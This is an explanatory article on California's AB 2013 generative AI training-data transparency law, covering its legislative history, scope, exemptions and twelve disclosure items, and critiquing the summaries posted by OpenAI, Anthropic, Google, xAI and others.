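# California's AB 2013: what the generative AI training data law requires

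## What is AB 2013, and why was it written?

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024), or AB 2013, is a state law that requires developers of generative AI to describe, on their own websites, the data they used to train it. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, video or audio resembling its training data. The law applies to systems available to the public in California, whether free or paid. Jacqui Irwin, a Democratic member of the State Assembly, wrote the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 28 September 2024, and the first deadline for posting was 1 January 2026.

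### Training data, fine-tuning and synthetic data

A training dataset is a collection of examples from which a program learns, such as web pages, photographs, recordings of speech, or a streaming service's viewing records. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2013* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing on 30 April 2024, explained the process to legislators. The program works through the data and adjusts itself to represent the data better. What it learns is spread across the connections of a neural network, and every piece of data influences every connection, so a developer cannot simply delete one article from a finished system. According to the staff, removing data meant training again from scratch, and they cited an estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took four to seven months.

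Training usually happens in stages. Initial training starts with a blank network and, for generative AI, uses a very large and general dataset. Fine-tuning further trains a network that already works, typically on a smaller dataset chosen for some purpose, such as a bank's past correspondence with customers. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model knows its own dataset but may know very little about the first one. AB 2013 counts fine-tuning as training, along with testing and validation, in which a developer checks how well the system performs on a set of examples. The committee's staff doubted that any of these belonged in the definition of training and suggested dealing with them elsewhere in the bill, but the legislature kept the wide definition.

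Synthetic data are artificial data that a developer makes from real "seed" data and that share some of the seed data's statistical characteristics. For example, a developer could use a hospital's records to create invented patients whose ages and diagnoses follow the real pattern. The staff saw synthetic data as useful where real data are scarce, sensitive or biased, and quoted a press report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected companies to train on AI-written text eventually. But synthetic data may miss real-world complexity, so a system may test well and then perform poorly in use. A badly designed dataset can also introduce its own biases.

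The staff worried most about model collapse, in which a system trained on its own outputs amplifies its errors until those outputs are useless. They borrowed an illustration from *Scientific American* in which researchers train a model on human writing, a second model on the first one's output, a third on the second's, and so on. The tenth model, asked about historical English architecture, produces gibberish about jackrabbits. This is an extreme case because each new model learns only from its predecessor's output, with no fresh human writing mixed in. The bill only requires developers to disclose whether they use synthetic data, and never restricted its use.

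### What Irwin and the committees wanted

Irwin is an engineer who once troubleshot launches of the US Navy's Trident II missiles. TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, named her legislator of the year in 2017. In KQED's *The Legislature's Top Expert on Tech is Taking on the Industry*, a profile from spring 2024, she traced her interest in training data to a meeting of state legislators from around the country, where a doctors' group discussed using AI in dispensing medication. Nobody could tell whether such systems had inherent biases, because the companies did not have to disclose what they had trained them on. This made Irwin think of a drug trial that enrolled only white suburban men.

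In her more general statement to the committees, she said that consumers' confidence in AI had not grown as fast as industry's adoption of it. She wanted to rebuild that confidence, starting with how training data is selected, which she saw as the foundation of AI. Consumers could use the published information to decide whether to trust a system, compare it with competitors, or take steps to address its shortcomings. For example, a clinic that learned its software was trained mostly on data from men could double-check the results for women.

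Legislative staff had concerns besides consumer confidence. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 25 June, argued that transparency about training data helps people find and reduce bias, address hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), and identify privacy and copyright problems. Both committees relied on a *New York Times* investigation from that April, which reported that Meta's managers had discussed gathering copyrighted material from across the internet even at the risk of lawsuits, and that Google and OpenAI had transcribed YouTube videos to obtain text. The Assembly staff also cited the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that had identified 3,226 entries of suspected child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a widely used set of images scraped from the web.

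Developers disclosed little about their training data voluntarily. The Senate staff noted that OpenAI had declined to describe how it built GPT-4's dataset, citing competition and safety, and quoted a finding that many companies do not document their training data even internally, for fear of what they would find. This makes a fair case that outsiders knew little about training data, but a weaker case for requiring developers to publish summaries of it. The Stanford researchers found the abuse images by going through entries in the dataset itself, and a developer that had never looked could have published an honest summary of LAION-5B without mentioning the images.

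### From "each dataset" to a "high-level summary"

The bill that Irwin introduced on 31 January 2024 was short and very broad. It covered AI of all kinds, including systems that only make predictions or recommendations. This first version of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) would have made developers post "a description of each dataset" with five items:

- its source or owner
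- a clear definition of each category of data in it
- the period in which the data were collected
- the dates of its first and last use in development
- whether the developer had bought it, licensed it or taken it from the public domain

A separate line required developers to disclose any use of synthetic data generation.

CalMatters' *AB 2013* (2024), which collects the bill's successive texts and the legislature's analyses, includes the amendments of 22 April. These expanded the list from five items to eleven. Developers would also have had to give the number of data points, provide sample values, state whether the dataset contained personal information, and describe any cleaning or processing. If a dataset combined several others, the developer would have had to make the same disclosures for each original. The amendments would also have required developers to post the information before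 each later release, instead of only once.

A week later the Assembly committee loosened the requirement. Its staff accepted that no single item on the list need be a secret, but warned that the items in combination might let competitors infer precisely which data a developer had used. A rival could match each dataset's owner, size, collection dates and sample values against collections that it could buy or scrape itself, and the sizes would reveal the proportions of the mix. So the committee replaced the "description" of "each dataset" with a "high-level summary" of "the datasets", wording that entered the bill on 2 May. The move from singular to plural probably matters as much as the word "high-level", because it lets a developer describe its data as a whole. The vaguer wording also makes it harder for a photographer to find out whether a company used her pictures. But the committee kept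 the long list underneath the new phrase and didn't define the phrase, so a developer still has to cover a good many specific points in its "high-level" summary.

The Senate's amendments loosened the bill further. On 17 June, the Senate allowed developers to give the number of data points in general ranges, dropped the rule about merged datasets, and made synthetic data the twelfth item on the list. The larger change came on 19 August, when it added the word "generative" before almost every mention of AI systems and gave the bill its first definition of generative AI. Software that prices insurance or recommends films was now outside the bill unless it also generates content. Developers would have to describe the types of data points, rather than give a "clear definition" of each data category with sample values. They would no longer have to describe how they cleaned and processed the data,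 only say whether they had done so and for what purpose. The August amendments also changed how the bill treated systems already on the market.

Some of the original reasons for the bill applied less well once it was narrowed to generative AI. The California Labor Federation had supported it because AI systems help employers decide whom to hire and how to rate their staff, but much of that software predicts or ranks without generating anything. The Senate's floor analysis of 20 August, one day after the amendment, still included the federation's unchanged argument about systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions". Irwin's own example was software for dispensing medication, which may well not be generative, and the final text does not count a hospital's medical staff as members of the public.

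### The objections

The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition of trade associations that opposed the bill unless amended. Its members included TechNet, the Software & Information Industry Association, and groups representing bankers, insurers and land title companies. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, opposed the bill outright. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for disclosure about AI, supported the bill, and its founders worked with Irwin on the text. Other supporters included the privacy groups Oakland Privacy and Secure Justice, the Concept Art Association, the Labor Federation and the California Democratic Party.

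The industry's main worry was trade secrets. Ronak Daylami of the Chamber of Commerce told the Assembly committee that the judgment used to select a model's data is itself proprietary, even if every dataset on the list is well known. The committee responded with the "high-level summary," which partly met the objection. Chamber of Progress was not satisfied and still argued in August that disclosure would reveal business strategies. It also complained that the words "but not be limited to" left companies guessing what else they had to publish. That complaint was fair, at least as a matter of drafting, because the words are still in the statute and nothing in it explains what more a developer might have to disclose.

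The coalition also wanted the bill to cover only high-risk systems, arguing that disclosures about low-risk AI would burden businesses for little or no public benefit. The Assembly staff discussed how the bill should define training, defended its definition of "developer" as "broad, but not vague", and called the requirements modest overall, but they did not address the proposal to sort systems by risk. By June the coalition was warning that the bill could cover regression models, which are ordinary statistical formulas. It asked for a definition based on a system's varying levels of autonomy, although the Assembly had put nearly those words into the bill on 2 May. The August amendment met much of the complaint, but it sorts systems by what they produce rather than how dangerous they are, so the bill covers a trivial image generator and may not cover a consequential predictive system. The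 Senate's list of registered opponents fell from eleven organisations on 28 June to three on 20 August, and the bankers, the insurers and the land title association were among those that dropped off. The timing suggests that the narrowing won them over, or at least that they no longer saw the bill as their concern.

In its letter, the Chamber also questioned whether disclosure would help consumers, arguing that a model's having trained on certain data does not mean it will perform as needed in a particular use. The staff had no direct answer beyond their premise that training data alone determine how useful and fair a system is. That premise is overstated, since two developers can build quite different systems from similar data. Supporters made the more defensible claim that the information is useful without being decisive. Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital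 rights group, told CalMatters that an ingredients list is sometimes easier to parse than tasting the finished dish and guessing. Transparency Coalition's *California’s Training Data Transparency Act moves to Senate floor* reported that Jai Jaisimha, a co-founder of the group, made a similar point to the Senate Judiciary Committee by comparing what people know about AI models with what they know about a pack of gum.

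Food labels work partly because they follow a fixed format, but the legislature prescribed no format for AB 2013's disclosures. Oakland Privacy, which supported the bill, had warned the Assembly committee that without some rules on presentation, developers might publish documents so technical that only a trained engineer could use them.

The industry also asked for an exemption for systems already in use and for an explicit bar on private lawsuits. The staff resisted both requests but suggested a narrow exception for cases where developers of older systems might have no record of when they used a dataset.

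### Passage

The Assembly's privacy committee approved the bill 8 to 1 on 30 April, and the full Assembly passed it 56 to 8 on 20 May. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 10 to 1 on 25 June. After the August amendments, the Senate passed it 38 to 0 on 26 August, according to Plural Policy's *AB 2013* (2024), though one Assembly analysis lists 39 votes in favor. The Assembly accepted the Senate's changes 75 to 0 the next day.

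Newsom signed AB 2013 on 28 September. He signed 17 AI bills within about thirty days, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *AB 2013* (2024), a client note dated 7 October. In the same period he vetoed SB 1047, a more contested bill on AI safety.

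## Which developers and systems does the law cover?

AB 2013 added two sections to California's Civil Code. Section 3110 defines the terms, and section 3111 creates the duty to post documentation. The law covers a developer that offers generative AI to the public in California if the system, or a substantial modification of it, was released on or after 1 January 2022 and none of three exemptions applies. Several of these terms are imprecise, and the statute does not direct any agency to write regulations clarifying them.

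### What counts as generative AI

The statute defines AI as a machine-based system that varies in its autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs "that can influence physical or virtual environments". To count as generative, the AI must also be able to produce "derived synthetic content" that resembles its training data. A chatbot trained on web pages fits this definition because it writes sentences like those on the pages, but a program that scores loan applicants almost certainly does not fit it.

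The statute lists text, images, video and audio only as examples, so a system that designs three-dimensional parts probably counts too. The definition also depends on what a system can generate, not its main use. A film recommendation service could therefore come under the law by adding a chat window. It is less clear how much its developer would then have to document, because the statute does not define "system or service". The chat window might count as its own system, or as part of a larger one that includes the recommendation engine and years of viewing records.

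### Developers and members of the public

A developer is a person, partnership, corporation, or state or local government agency that "designs, codes, produces, or substantially modifies" an AI system or service for use by members of the public. A county that builds a chatbot to answer questions about building permits is therefore a developer. The list does not include federal agencies. The law sets no minimum number of users, revenue or computing power, so a student who puts a small image generator online has the same duty as Google. It also has no exemption for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The developer can be anywhere in the world, as long as Californians can use the system, whether free or paid.

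The definition of a developer does not include people who merely use AI. The law firm Mintz, in *California’s GenAI Data Training Compliance Law AB 2013* (2026), told clients that the law applies to organizations "simply using" generative models, but an accountant who drafts letters with ChatGPT has not designed, coded, produced or modified an AI system or service. A furniture shop is a harder case if it rents access to a commercial model, writes instructions for answering customers' questions, and puts the resulting chatbot on its website. The shop has not trained a model in the ordinary sense, but it has arguably produced a service for the public. If that makes it a developer, it may have very little to report. The statute counts testing as training, so the data might consist of the sample questions the shop used to check the chatbot's answers.

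The statute excludes affiliates and a hospital's medical staff from "members of the public". Affiliates are ordinarily companies under common ownership or control, so a banking group can build a writing assistant for its own subsidiaries without posting anything. Doctors often practise at hospitals that do not employ them, which may be why the legislature mentioned medical staff separately. The exclusion does not apply to a tool that is also offered to patients.

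A more important uncertainty is whether business customers count as "members of the public". Until August 2024 the bill referred to systems for use by "a third party for free or for a fee", which would plainly have included a company that buys software for its staff. The Senate then replaced "third party" with "members of the public". If businesses don't count, much commercial AI falls outside the law. But the law specifically excludes affiliates, and there would be little reason to do that if no company counted. The staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also had business buyers in mind, since they complained that Californians could not make informed decisions when buying AI products for their businesses.

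Section 3111 adds the condition that the system be "publicly available to Californians for use". The law firm Foley & Lardner treated this as the key question in *I Build Generative AI Technology* (2024). Under that approach, the law covers a product that any firm can sign up for online, but probably not a model that a contractor builds for a single client.

### Companies that modify someone else's model

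The law defines a substantial modification as a new version, new release or other update that "materially changes" a system's functionality or performance, "including the results of retraining or fine tuning". A company that substantially modifies another company's system becomes a developer under the law, and every developer must post documentation before releasing a substantial modification of its own system.

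The statute does not define "materially". Fine-tuning a general chatbot into a Portuguese tutor surely changes its functionality, but fine-tuning it to sign off more politely may not. The closing words are more naturally read as examples of how a material change can come about, though someone could read them to mean that all fine-tuning counts, however slight. Although the law is about training data, the test depends on what the system does. A developer that adds web search to a chatbot may therefore have to post documentation again even if the training data is unchanged, while one that retrains on new data without noticeably changing the chatbot may not.

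The law may apply to a California start-up that fine-tunes an open-weight language model on recipes and releases the result as a free cooking assistant. Foley & Lardner's guide says that fine-tuning a third party's model can trigger the disclosure duty, and Morrison Foerster's *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (2026) also includes companies that fine-tune models among those covered. Goodwin, another law firm, warned that the definition could cover a vast array of businesses that build products on the leading models.

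Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), by contrast, write in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that the Senate's floor amendments restricted the duty to a system's original developers, even if a third party modifies the system. On this account, the start-up would have no such duty. The claim has a respectable source in an Assembly staff analysis of the Senate's amendments, which CalMatters reproduces. The analysis contains nearly the same statement and specifically mentions fine-tuning by third parties.

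The enacted definition contradicts the staff analysis. A person who "substantially modifies" a system for the public is a developer, and the August amendments that supposedly removed this duty defined substantial modification to include fine-tuning. The staff may have been loosely summarizing a narrower change. In June, the Senate changed "data used to train" to "data used by the developer to train", and limited the definition of training to testing, validating or fine-tuning "by the developer". These changes mean that the original developer need not report the recipes that somebody else later adds, but they don't imply that nobody has to. Courts start with a statute's words and turn to staff analyses mainly when the words are ambiguous, so the analysis would be a weak defense for the start-up.

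The start-up must therefore describe its recipes and any data it used for testing. Whether it must also describe the data used to train the original model depends on two inconsistent phrases in section 3111. The opening requires documentation about "the data used by the developer to train" the system. The high-level summary within that documentation must cover "the datasets used in the development of" the system, with no mention of who used them. The web pages used to train the original model were also used in the development of the cooking assistant, but not by the start-up.

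The better reading is that the start-up reports only the data it used itself. The summary is part of the documentation about data "used by the developer", so that narrower phrase should govern it. The staff of the Assembly's privacy committee read an earlier version of the bill the same way, writing that anyone who produces or substantially modifies a system through training must provide information about "the datasets they used". This is also the only reading that a small company could reliably comply with. As Goodwin pointed out, a developer working from a pretrained model may not be able to check in practice whether the original data were licensed or contained personal information.

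There is still a textual argument for the opposite reading. The legislature wrote "by the developer" to limit some items in the list, such as datasets "purchased or licensed by the developer", but left those words out of the phrase introducing the summary. A cautious company could name the model it started from and link to the original developer's documentation.

Having each developer report only its own data works well if the original developer has also posted a summary. But if the start-up had chosen a model released in 2021 and never updated, the original developer would not have to post one, and the public would learn about the recipes but not the far larger dataset used to train the original model. The statute also does not expressly require the start-up to name the model it began with. *Model Maps* (2026), a paper about tracing how AI models descend from one another, argues that the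 law requires developers to disclose whether they used synthetic data or filtering but not the exact sources on which the model depends, and that regulation should account for those dependencies.

### The 2022 and 2026 dates

The 2022 date determines only which systems the law covers. By 1 January 2026, developers had to post documentation for any covered system already available to the public. After that date, they must post documentation before each time they make a covered system, or a substantial modification of one, publicly available to Californians.

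AB 2013 took legal effect on 1 January 2025, a year before the posting deadline. Mintz and Goodwin both give 1 January 2026 as the effective date, but an ordinary California statute passed in 2024 took effect at the start of 2025 unless it provided otherwise, and AB 2013 did not. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3110* accordingly dates the definitions to 1 January 2025. The legislature did set a later date for another law from the same session, on identifying AI-generated content. The official note to that law, the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), gives 2025 as its effective date and 2026 as a separate "operative" date. The difference matters little for AB 2013, because no developer had to post anything until 1 January 2026.

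The 2022 cutoff depends on when a developer released a system, not on whether people could still use it afterwards. The statute therefore does not cover a chatbot that a company released in 2021 and has kept online, unchanged, ever since. *California Legislature Passes Generative AI Training Data Transparency Bill*, by the law firm Pillsbury, blurs this distinction by describing the bill as applying to systems "made available" since 2022.

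If the company materially updated the chatbot in 2023, the update is a substantial modification released after the cutoff, and documentation was due by 1 January 2026. The text is less clear about whether the company must describe the 2021 data or only the data added in 2023. Section 3111 refers to the data used to train "the generative artificial intelligence system or service", not the modification. If the updated chatbot still builds on the original training, the 2021 data helped to train it, and the same company did the training. The law therefore probably requires the company to describe both sets of data, though this partly removes the protection that the cutoff gives to older systems.

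It is even less clear whether the law covers a withdrawn model, such as an image generator that its developer released in 2023 and took offline in June 2025, six months before the deadline. The trade news site PPC Land reported in *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* that the law covers models released since 2022, "even those no longer in regular use". That is right for an old model that the developer still offers but hardly anyone uses, but it doesn't settle whether the law covers a model that is no longer available.

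Section 3111 can be read either way on whether a developer had to document a system withdrawn before 1 January 2026. If the words "is made publicly available" apply to that first deadline as well as to later releases, the developer did not have to provide documentation, because the system was no longer available. If they apply only to later releases, every system released since 2022 needed documentation by the deadline, even if it had been withdrawn. Irwin wanted to help consumers choose between products, which favors the first reading, since consumers can't choose a withdrawn product. An illustrator who suspects that the model was trained on her drawings would have good reason to prefer the second. And if the developer had published the model's weights, people could still be running copies they downloaded before the withdrawal.

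### The dispute over existing systems

Industry wanted a much later cutoff that would exempt every system already in use when the law took effect. The Assembly committee's staff resisted because the bill was meant to protect consumers, and they saw no clear reason to broadly exempt products that consumers could already use.

The Senate briefly had a more lenient rule for systems available before 1 January 2025. Under a clause added in the 17 June version of the bill, the summary for these systems had to use only information "reasonably available to the developer". A developer that could not find the information would have had to state that it was not reasonably available and describe how it had searched. This would have helped honest companies with poor records and given outsiders an account of the search to check, but it would also have favored companies that had kept no records over those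 with good ones.

On 19 August the Senate deleted the clause and, in the same amendments, added the 2022 cutoff. Systems released before 2022 became fully exempt, but those released between 2022 and 2024 lost their special treatment. This left most developers of generative AI worse off, since ChatGPT and nearly all of its competitors came out after the cutoff. The final text no longer requires the date a developer last used each dataset, one of the details that had worried the Assembly staff, but it still requires the date of first use. It has no provision for a developer that has searched properly and cannot find that date.

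AB 2013 covers old systems, but it does not penalize what developers did in the past. The word "retroactive" can therefore mislead. The Software & Information Industry Association was still complaining in August that the bill applied "retroactively", and Goodwin calls 1 January 2022 the law's "retroactive cutoff". But a company that trained a model on scraped web pages in 2023 and published nothing about them did not violate AB 2013 in 2023, 2024 or 2025. It violates the law only if it fails to post documentation once the duty applies.

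The burden is still real, because in 2023 xAI could not have chosen its data or kept its records with publication in mind. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* suggests that this lack of notice could strengthen xAI's argument that the law takes its property without compensation.

### The three exemptions

The first exemption is for a generative AI system "whose sole purpose is to help ensure security and integrity". The legislature borrowed the definition of "security and integrity" from California's consumer privacy law, where it covers:

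- a network's or information system's ability to detect incidents that threaten personal information, in storage or in transit, by undermining its confidentiality, integrity, authenticity or availability
- a business's ability to detect security incidents, to resist fraud, deception and other malicious or illegal acts, and to help prosecute the people behind them
- a business's ability to keep people physically safe

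AB 2013 extends this definition to any developer or user, so a city government or a charity can rely on it too. The exemption covers fraud prevention and physical safety as well as cybersecurity.

The words "sole purpose" limit the exemption. A tool that writes fake phishing emails so that companies can train their staff to recognize them probably qualifies. If the vendor also sells it for writing marketing emails, the tool has a second purpose and loses the exemption entirely, because the statute has no provision for documenting only the marketing use. The answer is less clear if the vendor sells the tool only for security training but customers decide to write advertisements with it. "Purpose" most naturally means the purpose for which the developer offers the system, but a vendor that welcomes the other use would have a weaker claim to the exemption. The vendor might also try selling two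 separate products built on one model, but the statute doesn't define "system", so it is hard to tell whether that would work.

The second exemption is for a system "whose sole purpose is the operation of aircraft in the national airspace". It does not cover a chatbot that answers mechanics' questions or helps passengers rebook flights. The third is for a system developed for "national security, military, or defense purposes", if its developer makes it available "only to a federal entity". The word "only" limits who can receive the system, not the purposes it is developed for, although PPC Land paraphrases the exemption as covering models developed "exclusively" for those purposes.

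The Senate added the aircraft and defense exemptions in June 2024, when the bill still covered all AI. They have much less effect now that the law covers only generative AI. Most software that flies aircraft does not generate synthetic content, and a system available only to a federal entity would probably not count as publicly available even without an exemption.

A defense contractor might build a model for the US Army to summarize intelligence reports, then also sell it to a California state agency. The sale ends the exemption for defense models, because the state agency is not a federal entity. But the contractor must post training data documentation only if the model is both for use by members of the public and publicly available to Californians. If a few dozen analysts at the agency use the model behind a login, it probably meets neither condition, although the statute's two exclusions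 from "members of the public" do not mention government customers. If the agency puts the model on its website for residents to use, the contractor will have a hard time arguing that it has no duty to post.

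## What must developers publish, and what have they published?

Section 3111 requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" that covers twelve listed items. The current wording appears in *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, an entry in AGORA, an archive of AI laws. That wording comes from a 2025 bill that made cleanup edits to California's codes. The bill corrected the grammar of one phrase and did not change the twelve items.

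| Item | What the developer must provide |
|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners of the datasets | A description |
| 2. How the datasets further the system's intended purpose | A description |
| 3. Number of data points | A figure, which may be a general range, or an estimate for datasets that keep changing |
| 4. Types of data points | A description |
| 5. Copyright, trademark or patent protection | Whether any data have it, or whether all are in the public domain |
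| 6. Purchase or licensing | Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets |
| 7. Personal information | Whether the datasets include it |
| 8. Aggregate consumer information | Whether the datasets include it |
| 9. Cleaning, processing or other modification | Whether the developer did any, and for what purpose |
| 10. Collection period | Dates, with a notice if collection is continuing |
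| 11. First use in development | Dates |
| 12. Synthetic data generation | Whether the system used or uses it; explaining why is optional |

Half of the twelve items are "whether" questions, and a developer could answer most of those in a word. The law uses the phrase "including, but not limited to" before both the summary and the list, so the documentation must include at least the summary, and the summary must cover at least the listed items.

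### Who has posted

On 16 January 2026, the law firm Goodwin reported in *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* that OpenAI and Anthropic had posted disclosures, and noted the lack of documentation from other developers. Shen and colleagues also found a disclosure from Google. Some months later, Tyler Johnston wrote in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* that xAI had posted one too, although it was suing to block the law. Neither Shen and colleagues nor Johnston mentions a disclosure from Meta or Microsoft, but those companies may have posted one.

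Smaller developers have also posted disclosures. QuillBot, which makes a writing assistant, presents its section 3111 disclosure in *AI Models and Training Data* as a series of clickable questions.

### Sources and purpose

Item 1 covers the "sources or owners" of the datasets. Because of the "or", a developer that licenses a million photographs from an agency can name the agency and leave out the photographers. The statute does not settle how specific a source has to be, so "source" could mean the internet as a whole or one newspaper's website.

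OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's public systems in fewer than 300 words. It lists publicly available data, data from partnerships, synthetic data, and information from users, human trainers and researchers. Anthropic's document is longer and goes through the items one by one, but its categories of data are similar. It adds that Anthropic gathers public web content with a general-purpose crawler, a program that visits web pages and copies them. According to Goodwin, neither company identifies a specific dataset.

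Google also posted a single brief statement covering products from its advertising tools and Pixel phones to Search, YouTube and Gemini. This makes it hard to tell whether Google trained an advertising tool on the same data as its chatbot. The law requires documentation before each substantial modification, but a summary this general rarely needs updating, so a developer can release one model after another without changing the text.

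The evidence on xAI's disclosure is thinner. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, says it names broad groups such as public internet data and third-party material, but the link there leads to xAI's safety framework (2025) under a different California law. xAI's disclosures under European rules are clearer. *Public summary of training content for Grok 4.5* (2026) lists scientific text, legal and official documents, social media posts and source code, along with content from third parties, users and contractors. *Public summary of training content for Grok 4.5 update for Grok 4.6* (2026), published a month later, lists posts on X instead of "social media posts".

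Johnston thinks answers as broad as "the internet" defeat the purpose of item 1. He wants to know whether a company trained on all of YouTube, research into biological threats, people's emails, or Anna's Archive, a large collection of pirated books. A developer could answer each of these questions in a sentence or two without listing individual files, so the phrase "high-level" does not obviously excuse leaving out the answers.

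Item 2 requires developers to describe how the datasets serve the system's purpose. OpenAI says that data help its systems "better understand human language and the world", which would be true of almost any text. The item could be more useful for a specialized product. For example, patients would want to know whether a tool for summarizing medical consultations was trained on transcripts of real consultations or on medical textbooks.

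### Number and types of data points

Item 3 is the only one that requires a quantity. The statute doesn't define a data point, so a developer could count web pages, images, or tokens, the short pieces a language model breaks text into. A collection of a million articles might contain a billion tokens, and either number would be a reasonable answer if the developer named the unit.

OpenAI reports "trillions of tokens" of text, images, audio and audiovisual content combined, which is arguably a general range, though a very wide one. Anthropic reports "billions of tokens". Johnston calls this an underestimate by four to six orders of magnitude, and points out that Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. If Anthropic used a similar amount, its total would be about 15,000 billion, so the low end of Johnston's estimate is plausible. The high end implies around a quadrillion tokens,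 and he gives no evidence for that. Anthropic could reply that 15,000 billion is still "billions", but a reader comparing the two disclosures would conclude that OpenAI uses perhaps a thousand times as much data as Anthropic, which is almost certainly wrong.

What a developer must disclose under item 4 depends on whether the data have labels. If a developer trains an image generator on photographs tagged with their subject and location, it must describe those types of label. For unlabeled data, such as ordinary web text, it only has to give the "general characteristics". Developers don't have to show what an entry looks like, because the legislature dropped the earlier requirement for sample values.

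Anthropic lists four types of data: text, images, human preference data (people's judgments about which of several answers is better), and safety and adversarial data. Johnston suspects audio is missing from the list, because Claude has a voice mode, but he acknowledges that the voice feature might be separate software attached to a text model. Anthropic describes the inputs of Claude Sonnet 5.5, a model from September 2026, as images and text "including voice dictation", which suggests that other software turns speech into text first.

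### Intellectual property and licensing

A work gets copyright protection as soon as somebody creates it, as Shen and colleagues point out, so any large crawl of the web will contain protected material. The answer to item 5 is therefore "yes" for practically every large language model, and an author learns very little from it. It would be more useful to know the terms on which the developer got the material. Item 6 requires developers to say whether they bought or licensed the datasets, but not how much they took without permission.

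OpenAI writes that its data include material that "may be protected by copyright" and material in the public domain. It doesn't use the words "purchased" or "licensed", and refers instead to data "that we partner with third parties to access". Google states that it uses protected material "under applicable licenses or pursuant to law". "Pursuant to law" presumably refers to fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. A photographer can't tell from Google's sentence whether it used her work under a license or relied on the law instead.

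Anthropic writes in its disclosure that its training data "may include material covered by third-party intellectual property rights". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), a staff analysis of a separate bill, gives more detail in its summary of a federal judge's findings in a lawsuit that book authors brought against the company. In 2021 and 2022, Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate sites. In 2024 it switched to buying millions of printed books, cutting them up and scanning the pages. It trained Claude on some of these copies and kept others for possible future use.

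Johnston argues that the disclosure should have mentioned both the pirated and the scanned books. AB 2013 covers only data used to train a system, so Anthropic did not have to report books that it only stored. For the pirated books it did train on, the company has a technical defense, because a pirate library is "publicly available" if that means anyone can download from it. Omitting the scanned books is harder to defend. Anthropic's *Model training notice*, a separate page about privacy, mentions "physical texts" among the material the company acquires, so it was evidently willing to publish that detail.

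Johnston also believes that Claude wrote the disclosure. The document has some of Claude's usual formatting, and the detection program Pangram classified all of it as AI-generated. He infers a 99.99 percent chance that he is right from the program's advertised false-positive rate of one in 10,000. That does not follow, because the probability also depends on how likely AI authorship was to begin with. He may well be right, but a lawyer could have written the same vague answers by hand, and Johnston considers Anthropic's disclosure perhaps the best of its peers'.

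### Personal and aggregate consumer information

Items 7 and 8 use definitions from California's consumer privacy law. Personal information is anything that someone could reasonably link to a particular consumer or household. Aggregate consumer information describes a group with individual identities removed, such as the average age of a shop's customers.

OpenAI says some of its data "may include" both personal information and aggregate consumer information. It adds that it takes steps to reduce personal information, and that users can opt out of having their content used for training and ask it to remove certain personal information from ChatGPT's responses. Anthropic says personal information is "incidentally" present in data from the internet, and that aggregate information may be present if web content or acquired datasets contain it. QuillBot likewise says aggregate consumer information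 "may incidentally appear". Google says more directly that some of its datasets "also include" aggregate consumer information, personal information, or both.

Johnston objects that Anthropic's answer on aggregate information is trivially true, because anyone could have written it without looking at the data. That seems right, and it applies to OpenAI's and QuillBot's answers as well. A developer can't inspect trillions of tokens one by one, but it can know without doing so that a crawl of the web contains people's names. The law requires developers to state whether the information is there, and writing that it "may" be there doesn't do that.

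Developers have little reason to be more precise. Shen and colleagues compare the problem to food labels. After the US required manufacturers to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because over-reporting carried little risk. Similarly, any developer can safely write "may include personal information," even one that has carefully removed it. Customers looking for a system trained without personal information then can't tell which developers took that care.

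### Cleaning, dates and synthetic data

Item 9 requires a developer to state whether it cleaned or otherwise modified its datasets, and why. OpenAI says it uses "a variety of techniques" to improve its models' performance and accuracy. This probably satisfies the text, since the legislature had removed the duty to explain how the cleaning worked. Goodwin reports that Anthropic gives slightly more detail, mentioning tools that obscure sensitive data. Johnston criticizes the statute itself for having no item on dangerous material, such as child abuse images or instructions for biological weapons, or on what a developer did to filter it out.

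Items 10 and 11 require dates. OpenAI began collecting data in about 2018, continues to do so, and first used its datasets for development in 2021. These single dates cover dozens of systems, so they do not show how recent any one model's information is. Anthropic refers readers to the document that accompanies each model for the collection period of its public data. Johnston found no such period in the document for Claude Opus 4.7, then the company's newest public model, and no dates of first use there or in the disclosure. If he is right, Anthropic did not answer item 11, and the fact that the law asks only for a "high-level" summary hardly excuses leaving out an item.

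Item 12 is the easiest to satisfy. OpenAI's whole answer is "We also develop our systems using synthetic data," which is probably enough. Google gives similar information in the documentation for an individual model. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* quotes the documentation for Gemini 3 Pro, which includes "AI-generated synthetic data" among its sources. Confirming the use of synthetic data does little to address the Assembly staff's worry about model collapse, because the danger depends on how much fresh human writing a developer mixes in.

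Item 12 also has a possible loophole, because the statute defines synthetic data generation in terms of seed data. A developer that has one model write a thousand arithmetic problems and trains another model on them might argue that it used no seed data. The large companies have not relied on this argument and report that they use synthetic data.

### OpenAI's summary for Europe

The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but the European Commission supplies a template for it. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2 September 2026) is seven pages long and covers only one model and its later releases.

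| | OpenAI's California summary | OpenAI's EU summary |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | "Trillions of tokens" across all media | More than 10 trillion tokens of text, 1 billion images, 1 million hours of audio and 1 million hours of video |
| Named public dataset | None | Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages |
| Named crawler | None | GPTBot |
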